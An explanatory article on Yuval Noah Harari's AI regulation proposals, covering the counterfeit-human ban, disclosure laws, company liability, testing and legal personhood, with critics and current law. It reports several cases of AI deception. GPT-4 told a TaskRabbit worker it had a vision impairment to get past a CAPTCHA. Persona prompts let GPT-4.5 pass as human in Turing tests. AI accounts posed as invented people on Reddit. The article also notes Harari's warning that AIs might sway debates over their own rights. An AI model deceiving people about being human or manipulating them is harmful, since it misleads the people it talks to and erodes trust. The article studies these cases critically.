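# Yuval Noah Harari's AI policy proposals, including a ban on counterfeit humans

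## Why Harari wants AI regulated

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian who since March 2023 has asked governments to put legal limits on artificial intelligence (AI). His best-known proposal is a ban on counterfeit humans, which he also calls fake humans, meaning AI systems presented so that people take them for humans. A weaker version, a disclosure rule, would legally require telling people when they are dealing with an AI. Harari also wants safety checks before AI systems are released to the public, and he wants companies to be legally liable for harm their algorithms cause. He would deny AI systems legal personhood, which would let them own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in their own name. He wants states to cooperate instead of racing to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks.

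Harari teaches history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. According to The Week's *India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans* (2025), readers knew him mainly as a scholar of medieval warfare until *Sapiens*, his history of humankind, came out in English in 2014. He has since written *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks that ends with AI. He and his husband, Itzik Yahav, founded the social impact company Sapienship. He is neither a computer scientist nor a lawyer, and most of his proposals state principles and leave the drafting to others.

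### The argument from language and trust

In March 2023, Harari wrote a New York Times op-ed with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticises the design of social media and AI. They urged world leaders to slow down and adapt their institutions, but Mollman (2023) pointed out in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’* that they offered no specific ideas for legislation. Harari made his full argument, which has six steps, a month later in a talk at the Frontiers Forum, *AI And The Future Of Humanity* (2023), and in an essay with much of the same wording, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, which The Economist published on 28 April.

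1. Large societies cooperate through language. Human rights, gods and money are not facts of biology or physics. People made them by telling stories and writing laws. More than 90% of money is only digital information, and it holds its value because people believe what bankers and finance ministers tell them about it.
2. AI now produces language as well as people do. Harari put the claim higher than that in the talk, saying that AI was passing the average human.
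3. AI is an agent and not a tool. An AI agent is an AI system that takes decisions and actions by itself towards a goal. Harari adds the power to invent: a printing press can spread a book but cannot write one, whereas AI can produce new ideas.
4. AI can form intimate relationships with millions of people at once. It needs no feelings for this, only the ability to arouse them. Harari's example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and who lost his job over it. Harari thinks Lemoine was probably wrong. What strikes him is that a man gave up a lucrative post for the sake of a chatbot.
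5. Democracy is a conversation, and it needs trust between humans. Someone who argues about abortion or climate change with a bot is wasting the effort, because the bot has no opinion to change. Meanwhile each exchange gives the bot more to work with in changing theirs.
6. So law must protect that conversation, and soon. Citizens who can no longer hold a meaningful debate cannot agree democratically on rules for AI, though an authoritarian government might still impose some.

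Harari also uses the last step to answer the worry that regulation would let dictatorships pull ahead. He thinks careless deployment would give them the advantage, because it creates chaos, and closed regimes contain chaos more easily than open societies do.

Harari's argument requires AI's language to be persuasive, but not necessarily accurate. This partly answers the fair objection that the second step was premature in 2023, when chatbots often made factual mistakes. *Nexus* cites an experiment in which, according to Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, participants were good at seeing through disinformation written by humans but fell for disinformation written by AI.

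The fifth step has weaker support. Harari points out that Americans have the most powerful information technology in history and cannot agree on who won the 2020 election or whether vaccines work, but the timing alone does not show that algorithms caused the disagreement. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook's owner, Meta, raised this doubt in a debate with Harari that the French weekly Le Point arranged in spring 2023. *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence* (Grallet and Pons, 2023) records LeCun asking whether communication technology had merely made an old problem more visible. He mentioned a study by colleagues at New York University in which the people who clicked on lurid clickbait were mostly around 65, and he expected people who grew up with the internet to be harder to fool. Earlier in the debate, Harari had said he wanted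 to slow deployment because democracies take decades to understand a change and reach a decision about it. LeCun's doubt does little to weaken the case for a disclosure rule, which depends on whether people can trust that they are talking to a person, whatever divided Americans before 2023.

### What the statements of 2026 added

In 2023 Harari worried mainly about what people would hear and believe. By 2026 he talked at least as much about who would run banks, courts and companies.

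Harari's main example is finance. In *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump’s Core Delusion* (2026), an interview with the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein, he recalled the collateralized debt obligations of the 2000s, bundles of loans so intricate that almost nobody understood them, including the politicians who were supposed to regulate them. They made billions for some years, and then the system crashed. Harari expects AI to invent far more complicated instruments, until no president or central banker understands the financial system. People would then be like a horse at a market, which can see a coin change hands but doesn't know that its owner has sold it.

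In 2023 Harari warned that trust would collapse. In an Economist interview of August 2026, which ИноСМИ published in Russian as *ИИ нас победит* (2026), he said instead that trust was moving from people to machines. In this account, people who distrust bankers trust the algorithms behind cryptocurrencies, and people who distrust editors let an algorithm choose their news. This claim is more precise, and it is harder to address with a disclosure rule, because someone who knowingly prefers the machine has not been deceived.

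In a talk in Milan, published on 30 October, Harari explained how software without a body could come to hold power. A banker who cannot use an axe can still clear a forest by moving documents through a financial system, and AI can handle more documents than any banker. In *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)*, Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, judged the forecasts in that talk to have "more elegance than evidence", which seems right. Neely accepted the narrower point that an AI system holds institutional power once an organisation connects its outputs to money, permissions and decisions.

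Harari also compared AI systems to immigrants when speaking to Klein. People who oppose immigration fear for jobs, culture and political loyalty, and he thinks all three fears are justified about AIs, most of which will answer to the United States or China. The Kyrgyz outlet K-News headlined its commentary on a talk he gave in Prague with the coming age of "digital vassal states" (*Харари*, 2026).

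Harari has also added superintelligence to his case for regulation. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) reports that, at a London event in October 2026, he said he knew of no case in history or evolution in which a less intelligent entity controlled a more intelligent one. He had earlier offered a partial exception himself. In Gardels's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a conversation about *Nexus* with the editor of the magazine Noema, he observed that nuclear physicists usually take their orders from experts in ideology or theology. LeCun had made a similar point about himself, as a manager who tried to hire only people smarter than he was. These examples show that control can depend on institutions as well as intellect, though neither involves a gap as wide as the one between chickens and humans, which was Harari's comparison in London. Harari does not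 think the outcome is settled. In the August interview, he called talk of inevitability irresponsible and said that in 2026 humans were still in control.

The table gives the main proposals in order.

| Date | Venue | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter of the Future of Life Institute, which Harari signed | Six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| 24 March 2023 | New York Times op-ed | Buy time; no specific law |
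| April 2023 | Frontiers Forum talk | Safety before release; disclosure rule; no free speech for bots |
| 28 April 2023 | Essay in The Economist | Regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration; disclosure rule |
| July 2023 | AI for Good summit, Geneva | Criminal penalties for making counterfeit humans |
| Autumn 2024 | *Nexus* and interviews about it | Ban on counterfeit humans; company liability for algorithms |
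| January 2026 | World Economic Forum, Davos | No legal personhood for AI |
| 26 May 2026 | The Ezra Klein Show | A law stating that AIs are not persons |
| 5 October 2026 | Union Chapel, London | No race to superintelligence; use existing AI in medicine and transport |

### Agent or tool

The third step has drawn the most criticism, and Harari came to it gradually. He wrote of "AI tools" throughout the Economist essay. In the Frontiers talk he began with "inorganic agents" and then went back to speaking of tools. In the Le Point debate he called AI "the first tool" in history able to make decisions by itself. He settled on a strict distinction between tools and agents only later, telling Gardels in 2024 that AI "is not a tool. It's an agent." By then he had proposed the disclosure rule and the safety regulator.

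LeCun rejected the milder form of the idea. He said a knife can be used to cook or kill, and that users always determine what algorithms do, because algorithms adapt to what users want. Harari answered that a knife cannot decide whether to murder someone or save a life in surgery. He cited Facebook, whose managers told an algorithm to maximise traffic. He thinks they did not ask it to spread hatred, but the algorithm learned that hatred kept people engaged. LeCun said this was a fair description of Facebook in about 2015 but was outdated by 2023, because the company had measured the effects and rebuilt its ranking system. He was defending his employer's product and gave no figures. Still, the episode partly supports both men, because the algorithm did something its makers had not planned and they were able to change it.

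LeCun's reply leaves out the company that sits between the user and the algorithm and profits from both. Klein put that objection better in 2026. He argued that chatbots don't need to say "I" or praise the user, and that companies design them to do so because it attaches people to the product. He called the comparison with immigrants provocative and pointed out that human migrants come because they want a better life, whereas the most powerful people in society are bringing AI in, some for profit and some to get ahead of China. Dialektika's *The Philosophical Misdiagnosis of AI by Yuval Noah Harari* goes further and accuses Harari of confusing the tool with its users and so losing sight of human responsibility.

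Other criticisms do not address Harari's argument. Dialektika also suggests that he credits AI with a conscience, but he says in both April 2023 texts that AI shows no sign of consciousness. Robinson, in his review *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, objects that AI only simulates thought. Harari can accept this, because he defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and distinguishes it from feeling. The program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go without being happy about it, and a system can refuse someone a loan whether or not it understands what a loan is.

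Harari has been less careful about human control. At the Frontiers Forum, Françoise Baylis, a philosopher in the audience, asked why he preferred "alien" to "artificial", a word that implies some human control. Harari called that implication wishful thinking and said that nobody knew how to pull the plug any more. Weeks later he told Le Point that humans were still in control for now, and he said the same in August 2026. The later statements are more defensible, and they are compatible with the laws he wants.

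Harari agreed with Klein about the companies and used the point to argue for legislation. He said the firms that make AI have an interest in escaping liability, and treating AIs as persons would let them do so. On social media this has in effect already happened, since almost nobody answers for the lies that bots spread. Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026) introduces another of his interviews with the message that people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. In an exchange transcribed by The Singju Post, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked him whether the misuse would come from people or from AI. Harari said it would come from people at first, and later from AI if we are not careful.

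That concedes most of the objection for the present, but the word "agent" still causes a problem. When Harari tells Gardels that Mark Zuckerberg and his peers never meant to spread hatred, and that the algorithms did something unanticipated, he gives a company's lawyers a defence. Harari himself told Klein that the algorithms pursued engagement because they had been given that goal. Somebody at the company chose it. Neely's version avoids the problem by dropping the label. He asks which decisions a system can trigger without a human signature, and who can contest them.

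Most of Harari's proposals do not depend on the premise that AI is more than a tool. A ban on counterfeit humans, or a disclosure rule, makes sense even for a simple scripted bot if people mistake it for a person. Denying bots free speech requires only the view that the right belongs to humans. Company liability is, if anything, easier to justify when AI is a tool, because nobody else can be blamed.

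Harari models safety testing on the approval of medicines, although medicines, unlike AI in his account, are not agents. Unpredictable behaviour would be another reason to test AI, but he takes the claim of unpredictability so far that it begins to undermine the proposal. He told Gardels that anything whose actions we could fully anticipate would not be AI, and that people who trust in built-in safety mechanisms and regulations have misunderstood what they face. If that were strictly true, a regulator could learn little from testing an AI before release.

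Harari gives two reasons for an exclusion law, which declares that AI systems cannot be legal persons. The first, his fear of companies with no humans in them, assumes that AI can make the decisions that people now make for a corporation. The second, that personhood would shield the makers of AI from liability, applies even if AI is only a tool. Of his proposals, the one against racing to superintelligence depends most heavily on step three, at least in the form he gave it in London, where the danger was that humans would lose control to something cleverer than themselves.

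## Outlawing AI that poses as a human

Harari's proposed ban began as a labelling rule, and within three months the proposal included a prison term. In his Economist essay of April 2023, he wrote that the first regulation he would suggest was to make AI disclose that it is AI. A few weeks later, in Lisbon, he called on governments to outlaw the counterfeiting of humans, as they already outlaw the counterfeiting of money. According to CFHU, the Canadian Friends of the Hebrew University, he meant that an AI would have to warn users that they were talking to a machine, so at that stage the ban was the same as the disclosure rule.

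Harari added penalties to his proposed ban in July 2023, at the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva. Mollman (2023) reported in *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail'* that Harari argued fake people would do to society what fake money threatens to do to the financial system. He proposed 20 years in jail for anyone who fakes people, and the same for anyone who allows fake people on a platform "without taking effective countermeasures". He thought technology companies facing such sentences would soon find a way to keep the fakes out. Building a bot would stay legal, but passing it off in public as a person would be a crime. An AI doctor would be welcome as long as patients knew it was not human.

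Harari did not mention prison in his New York Times essay of 4 September 2024, which he adapted from *Nexus*. An abridged version circulates as *Why we should ban AI that pretends to be human*. He supports the ban in the essay with two cases, but it would cover only the first. In that case, testers working with OpenAI asked its model GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. GPT-4 contacted a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit, who asked whether it was a robot. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

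In the second case, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Elizabeth II. He had exchanged 5,280 messages with a chatbot girlfriend, which encouraged him. But the chatbot came from Replika, an app that openly offers AI companions, so requiring it to disclose that it was an AI would probably have changed little. The case better supports rules on how companion chatbots behave.

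Harari's more recent worries also extend to AIs that openly identify themselves as AIs. OECD's *Yuval Noah Harari Warns of AI Manipulation in Rights and Policy Debates* (2026) records his warning that AIs could use information about individual people to sway debates over the AIs' own rights.

### Earlier and stricter versions

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, proposed a similar law eight years before Harari did. *Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) takes its name from the computing pioneer Alan Turing and from Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every motor vehicle. Walsh's law would require designers to make autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else and that identify themselves at the start of any interaction, even with another machine. For example, a bot sent to negotiate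 for a car should be able to distinguish a salesman from the dealer's bot.

Walsh presented this as a summary of intent and left the drafting to lawyers, but he was franker than Harari about the difficulties. The 1865 act restricted cars more than safety required, which benefited the railways, and Parliament withdrew it in 1896. Walsh accepted that interactive fiction and, more controversially, care for the elderly might benefit from machines that pass as human. He was also unsure what to do about text. Associated Press was already using software to write most of its reports on US corporate earnings. Readers might want a label on a football report but may not need one on a table of share prices.

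The philosopher Daniel Dennett published his own version of the proposal in The Atlantic in May 2023. The extracts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* call for laws against both making counterfeit people and "passing along" counterfeit people. Unlike Harari, Dennett described a mechanism. He wanted AI output to carry a watermark comparable to the EURion constellation, a pattern on most of the world's banknotes that helps machines recognise them as currency. Manufacturers would equip phones, computers and televisions with software that interrupts a fake with a warning, and anyone who disabled the watermark would face "horrific penalties". The scheme's main attraction is that users wouldn't have to detect fakes themselves, but it needs the cooperation of every device maker and does little about text from a model that somebody has downloaded and altered.

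Current Affairs' *Ban Lifelike AI Immediately* goes further than any of them, demanding that robots look and sound like robots. Under that rule, Harari's AI doctor would be illegal if it had a convincing human voice, even if it clearly identified itself as an AI.

### Three duties under one slogan

A ban on counterfeit humans combines three duties that fall on different parties: operators must make their bots identify themselves, makers must not build systems designed to pass as people, and platforms must find and remove impostors. Three ordinary cases show how much these duties differ.

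| Case | Bots must identify themselves | Makers must not build impostors | Platforms must remove impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's customer-service bot uses a human name and never mentions AI | The shop is in breach | Whoever wrote the human persona is in breach | No outside platform is involved |
| A person posts an opinion that AI drafted | No breach, because a person is speaking | No breach | Nothing to remove |
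| Readers mistake an anonymous human for a bot | No breach | No breach | The platform may remove a real person |

A one-line notice is enough for the shop's bot. The AI-drafted post is harder, because a law requiring labels on all AI text would cover it. Harari's reasons for a ban do not apply to the post, since its author holds the opinion and a reply might change their mind. That would change if the same author ran 500 accounts under invented names, even if a human approved every word. The anonymous human has violated none of the duties but could still lose an account.

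The comparison with money fits the first two duties well. Someone who receives a forged note usually cannot check it, the damage spreads to people who never touched it, and the law punishes those who knowingly pass forgeries as well as those who print them. Toy money is legal as long as nobody could mistake it for real money, and Harari would treat a bot that identifies itself in roughly the same way.

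The comparison with counterfeit money works badly for detection. A central bank knows which notes it has printed, but a platform has no register of humans to check an account against. A post can also be partly a person's work and partly a machine's, whereas a note is either genuine or forged. The philosopher Eric Schliesser also questions the history behind the comparison. In *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), he argues that forgery mainly hurt the sovereign, who needed control of the currency to collect taxes and pay salaries, and that forged coins sometimes helped trade when gold and silver were short. States dropped the death penalty for forgery in the nineteenth century. Schliesser takes the danger of fake people seriously, but he fears that governments will go too far and build a surveillance society to prevent it.

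### Telling people from machines

The platform duty depends on detection, which is difficult when most accounts are real. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, 5% of them are fake, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would flag 47,500 of the 50,000 fakes but also 47,500 of the 950,000 humans, so half of the flagged accounts would belong to real people. If only 1% of accounts were fake, it would flag 9,500 fakes and 49,500 humans.

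In the original example, the detector would have to be right about humans roughly 99.95% of the time for only one in a hundred flags to be wrong. Harari's prison terms would worsen the problem of wrongful flags, because executives would risk 20 years in prison for missing fakes but only a complaint for deleting a real person's account.

Unaided people do much worse than 95%. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 participants, about half of them students, for 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators chose it over the real human 73% of the time. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time with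 the same prompt. Without the persona, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa-3.1.

These figures also measure how often people mistake a human for a machine, because every wrong choice meant judging the real person to be the machine. That happened in 23% of the games against ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators who knew more about language models were not consistently better at telling the two apart. People may do worse outside the laboratory, since the participants were told that one of their two conversation partners was a machine.

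The persona result matters for the second duty because a few lines of instructions roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success, and anyone who deploys a model can write such lines. A law that covered only the companies that train models would therefore miss many of the people responsible for impostors. Both prompts told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, so the 36% does not show how it behaves when nobody asks it to deceive.

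Speech was still somewhat easier to judge in early 2026. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test with spoken dialogues, human judges were right 73% of the time. They mistook 30% of the conversations between two humans for conversations with a machine. Nine AI models did worse as judges, averaging 45%, and the best reached 63%.

In the best-known field experiment, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on r/changemyview for several months from November 2024 without telling its users. On this Reddit forum, users post an opinion and give credit to anyone who changes it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some in the voice of invented people such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones, but this ratio is rough because they had not randomly assigned human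 writers for comparison. They decided not to publish after a public outcry. The forum already had a rule against undisclosed AI, and its moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers themselves.

### Proving that an account is human

If platforms cannot reliably detect fake humans, they could let real people prove they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital proof that an account belongs to a real person, designed not to reveal who that person is. The research group included staff from OpenAI and Microsoft.

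An issuer, such as a tax office, confirms in person or against a physical document that an applicant exists, and gives each applicant at most one credential. The holder keeps it on a phone. When she joins a forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic message that shows she has a valid credential without revealing which one. The forum sees only a pseudonym that works nowhere else. If it bans her, she cannot return with the same credential. Another site receives a different pseudonym, and the two sites cannot link her accounts even if they pool their records with the issuer. This assumes that AI can neither appear in person nor break the cryptography.

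A credential would let the anonymous human in the table answer a false accusation without giving a name. It would also limit the size of a bot army to the number of people willing to lend out their credentials. But it would not show who wrote a message, and Adler and colleagues concede that a dating site would struggle to tell whether a verified user had handed the conversation to an AI. They also see a benefit in letting an AI use a person's credential, because an openly artificial assistant could then prove that it acts for a real person.

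Credentials can harm anonymous speech even if the cryptography works. Dissidents may fear being traced, and that fear alone could silence them. Readers may start to dismiss anyone without a credential. A hostile government could deny credentials to its critics, and about 850 million people have no official identity document to apply with. The issuer would also gain power. One candidate is Worldcoin, which verifies people by scanning their irises. Mollman notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cofounded it. Schliesser's warning applies most strongly if credentials become compulsory. A voluntary credential that adds privileges is easier to defend than one people need in order to speak.

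### Whether labels weaken persuasion

The disclosure rule avoids most of these problems, but several trials have found that disclosure does not make AI less persuasive.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and a third nothing about who wrote it. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The AI and human labels didn't differ significantly overall either, although older participants responded less well to the AI label.

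Labelling AI also made no detectable difference to persuasion in conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a disclosure modelled on EU rules. Of the people shown the disclosure, 97.8% remembered it afterwards. The trial was large enough to rule out the disclosure changing persuasion by more than 3.7 points in either direction. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce persuasion.

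*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people with a chatbot that flattered its users. A plain AI notice did not change how people saw the chatbot. Stronger warnings about flattery made it seem less objective but had little effect on whether people took its advice.

These results weaken Harari's argument that a ban would stop bots from swaying people, because a label does not prevent this if people read and remember it but ignore it. His argument about wasted effort still holds, because people who know they are debating a bot can stop trying to persuade it.

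The trials also leave out the situation that worries Harari most. People who chat with an unlabelled chatbot in a study may well guess what it is, so a label may tell them nothing new. The human-expert label in the study by Gallegos and colleagues comes closest to a real deception, but it involved a single message from a stranger. None of the three trials tested a fake friendship lasting several months, or a thousand fake citizens who all seem to agree. A ban could plausibly do more good in those cases than a label does on a single argument.

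### The free-speech objection

Harari expected technology companies and libertarians to object that a ban violates freedom of speech. He answers that free speech is a human right and should be reserved for humans. This rebuts anyone who claims the right for the bot itself, which is a question of legal personhood. It does not address the free speech rights of the people who run the bot or interact with it.

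A campaigner who programs a bot to post her arguments is speaking through software, much as a pamphleteer speaks through a press. She may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Adler and colleagues quote the US Supreme Court's description of anonymous speech as "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". Audiences also have rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the same court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The court relied on the readers' rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign senders had any.

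The rejoinder is a strong argument against removal but a much weaker one against disclosure. A required label leaves every word available, tells the audience something it wants to know, and need not name the campaigner. But it forces her to say something, so a court would probably still ask how broad the duty is. A rule for bots that hold conversations is easier to justify than one covering every sentence that software helped to write. Platform liability is the hardest to defend, because it would also suppress the speech of people wrongly flagged as bots.

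### The law in December 2026

Legislators have mostly chosen disclosure, and none of the laws below sends anyone to prison for presenting an AI as a person.

| Law | What it requires | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (start date 2 August 2026) | Providers must design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
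| California's bot law (since July 2019) | Nobody may use a bot to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote | None of its own; state law on unfair competition allows up to $2,500 per violation |
| California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243 (since January 2026) | Operators must give notice if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, and must remind known minors at least every three hours | Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
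| China's labelling measures (since September 2025) | AI-generated content must carry visible labels and hidden metadata; platforms must check for them and mark suspected AI content | Regulators apply existing laws |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act comes closest to what Harari asked for in April 2023. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply, but only with the separate duty to put machine-readable marks on generated content. The article also deals sensibly with AI-drafted posts, requiring a label on text about matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

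China goes furthest in regulating platforms, which must label content but don't have to remove fake people. In December 2025, its internet regulator also published draft rules requiring providers of human-like AI to remind users that they are not talking to a person, and to prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

California's bot law, by contrast, expressly places no duty on platforms. It also applies only to bots intended to deceive people in order to make a sale or influence a vote. An account like those in the Zurich experiment, which argues about abortion under an invented identity without seeking money or a vote, would fall outside the law. Harari used almost exactly this kind of conversation to explain why he wanted a law. In the EU, the same account would probably breach Article 50, though a regulator would have to find out who was running it.

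## Company liability, safety testing and international cooperation

Harari also wants companies to be liable for what their algorithms promote, but not for what their users write. This proposal addresses the case where a real person posts a lie under a real name and a platform then shows it to millions of strangers, which neither a ban on counterfeit humans nor a disclosure rule would affect.

### What users post and what algorithms promote

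Harari's main example in *Nexus* is Myanmar, where Facebook's algorithms spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, around the time of the army's attacks on them in 2016 and 2017. He blames Facebook because users also posted cooking lessons and sermons on compassion, but its algorithms recommended the incitement instead.

Harari gave the fullest version of the argument in an October 2024 discussion with Aza Raskin, transcribed in the Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari*. He considers publishing a conspiracy theory an exercise of free speech and is wary of letting Facebook or TikTok censor people who do it. But if a company's algorithm picks the conspiracy theory over a biology lesson, he thinks the company has made an editorial choice and should be held responsible for it. He noted that news editors were among the first people whose jobs were automated. In Tokyo in March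 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Sapiens' Yuval Harari*, he complained that American technology companies edit the news through algorithms but refuse the responsibility of gatekeepers.

Harari's proposal is modest compared with newspaper law. A newspaper that prints a reader's libellous letter is usually liable for it, whereas Harari would make a platform liable for the same letter only if it promoted it. Suppose a user with 2,000 followers posts a false cure for cancer, and the platform recommends it to 3 million other people. The company would not be liable for harm to the followers, who chose to read the author, but it might be liable for harm among the 3 million. It could avoid that liability by not recommending the post, without having to delete it.

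The line is harder to draw in practice, because every feed needs some order, and even one that shows the newest posts first favours people who post constantly. A platform that fears lawsuits might also stop recommending true accusations against anyone rich enough to sue, and a post that no feed recommends may reach almost nobody.

Harari does not specify how much fault a claimant would have to prove. If the law required intent, Facebook would usually win, since Harari accepts that it meant no harm. Under strict liability, the company would pay for the harm however careful it had been. Under a negligence standard, which lies between the two, it would be liable if it had ignored a reasonable precaution. Raskin described one such precaution, citing documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen took from Facebook. The company could have removed the share button once a post had been passed on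 twice, and he said this would have reduced misinformation and hate speech more than the billions it spent on moderation. Facebook declined because engagement would have fallen slightly. If Raskin is right, a court could find Facebook negligent without ruling on any individual post.

### Liability in American and European law

In the United States, the main obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Judges disagree about whether it also protects recommendations. Two federal appeals courts have held that it does, one in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) and the other in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a case about the radicalisation of the man who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston. But in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a third appeals court allowed a mother to sue over the death of her ten-year-old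 daughter, who had tried a choking "challenge" that TikTok's algorithm recommended to her. The judges drew nearly the same distinction as Harari by treating the recommendation as TikTok's own speech.

That reasoning also gives companies a new defence. The judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from the same year that treated some feed curation as expression protected by the First Amendment. If a platform loses its immunity because a recommendation is its own speech, it can therefore argue that the Constitution protects that speech. Harari's answer that bots have no free speech rights does not rebut this argument, because American law gives such rights to companies.

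Other claimants have avoided the problem by suing over a product's design. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Her lawyers attacked features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. This approach works for a person with an identifiable injury, but it would be hard to use for Harari's larger complaint that algorithms have damaged democracy, because no single claimant suffers that harm.

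European law has moved both towards and away from Harari's position. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the harmful output of its AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. But the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people need to prove a defect but not negligence. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after its release. This will make it harder for a company to escape liability by arguing that its algorithm learned the harmful behaviour by itself.

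Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not for the distortion of an election. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to covering that harm, since it requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their recommendation systems pose to elections and public debate. Platforms that break these rules can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but the money goes to the authorities rather than the people harmed.

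### Testing before release

Liability applies after harm has occurred, so Harari also wants companies to test AI before they release it. In a 2023 Economist essay quoted by Econlib, he compared AI to medicines, which companies must test for both short-term and long-term side effects. In Geneva that July, he added cars to the comparison. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter, has made the same comparison with medicines. Digital Watch's *Town Hall* summarises his complaint that companies can offer AI girlfriends to children with almost no oversight.

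A new drug usually goes through three stages of human trials. The company first gives it to a few dozen people to look for dangerous reactions, then to perhaps a few hundred patients to find a useful dose. Finally, it gives the drug to hundreds or thousands of patients and compares them with a group on a placebo or an existing treatment. The regulator reviews the results and continues to collect reports of side effects after approval. It can withdraw the drug if the side effects are serious enough.

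This procedure only partly suits AI. A drug has a stated purpose, whereas the same chatbot might write a poem, give medical advice or help with an attack. Some harms also appear only when a whole society uses a product. If Facebook had tested its news feed on 5,000 people in 2009, it might well have found that they enjoyed it and used it for longer, but not what would happen once political parties rewrote their messages to suit the algorithm, as Raskin says they later did. Harari accepted this point in the 2024 discussion, saying there was "no way to test history in a laboratory".

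Harari proposes building institutions that can respond to problems as they appear. He told Raskin that regulations are teeth, and that governments first need eyes to know what to bite. Such an institution would need enough money to attract talented people and give them access to the newest technology. *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reports that in September 2023 he had suggested a tax on major AI investments to pay for regulation. In May 2024, when announcing a paper on AI risk that Harari co-wrote, the University of Oxford put the annual budget of the US AI Safety Institute at $10 million and that of the Food and Drug Administration at $6.7 billion. A 1% tax on one company's $10 billion investment would have raised $100 million, ten times the institute's annual budget.

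Monitoring a model after release works well if it runs on the company's own computers, where the company can change it or switch it off, but poorly if anyone can download it, because nobody can recall the copies.

The Sociable's *While we are learning to use AI, it is learning to use us* (2023) quotes Michael Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, arguing that governments should not regulate AI until it is causing meaningful harm. This makes sense if the harm is small and reversible. Harari replies that industrialisation improved almost every measure of human welfare between 1800 and 2000, but that humanity went through imperialism, fascism and communism on the way. He gives humanity a C minus for how it handled industrialisation and doubts that this would be good enough with AI.

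Delay also causes deaths. Harari himself expects self-driving vehicles to save about a million people a year, so a regulator that held them back a year longer than necessary would do great harm. That is a reason to match the tests to the risk and set deadlines for decisions.

One objection is that large companies may capture the regulator and write rules that only they can afford to follow. A $50 million testing programme would take 0.5% of a $10 billion research budget but would ruin a company that has raised $50 million in total. Exempting small and predictable models would reduce this burden, but it would do little to stop the largest firms from influencing the rules they must obey.

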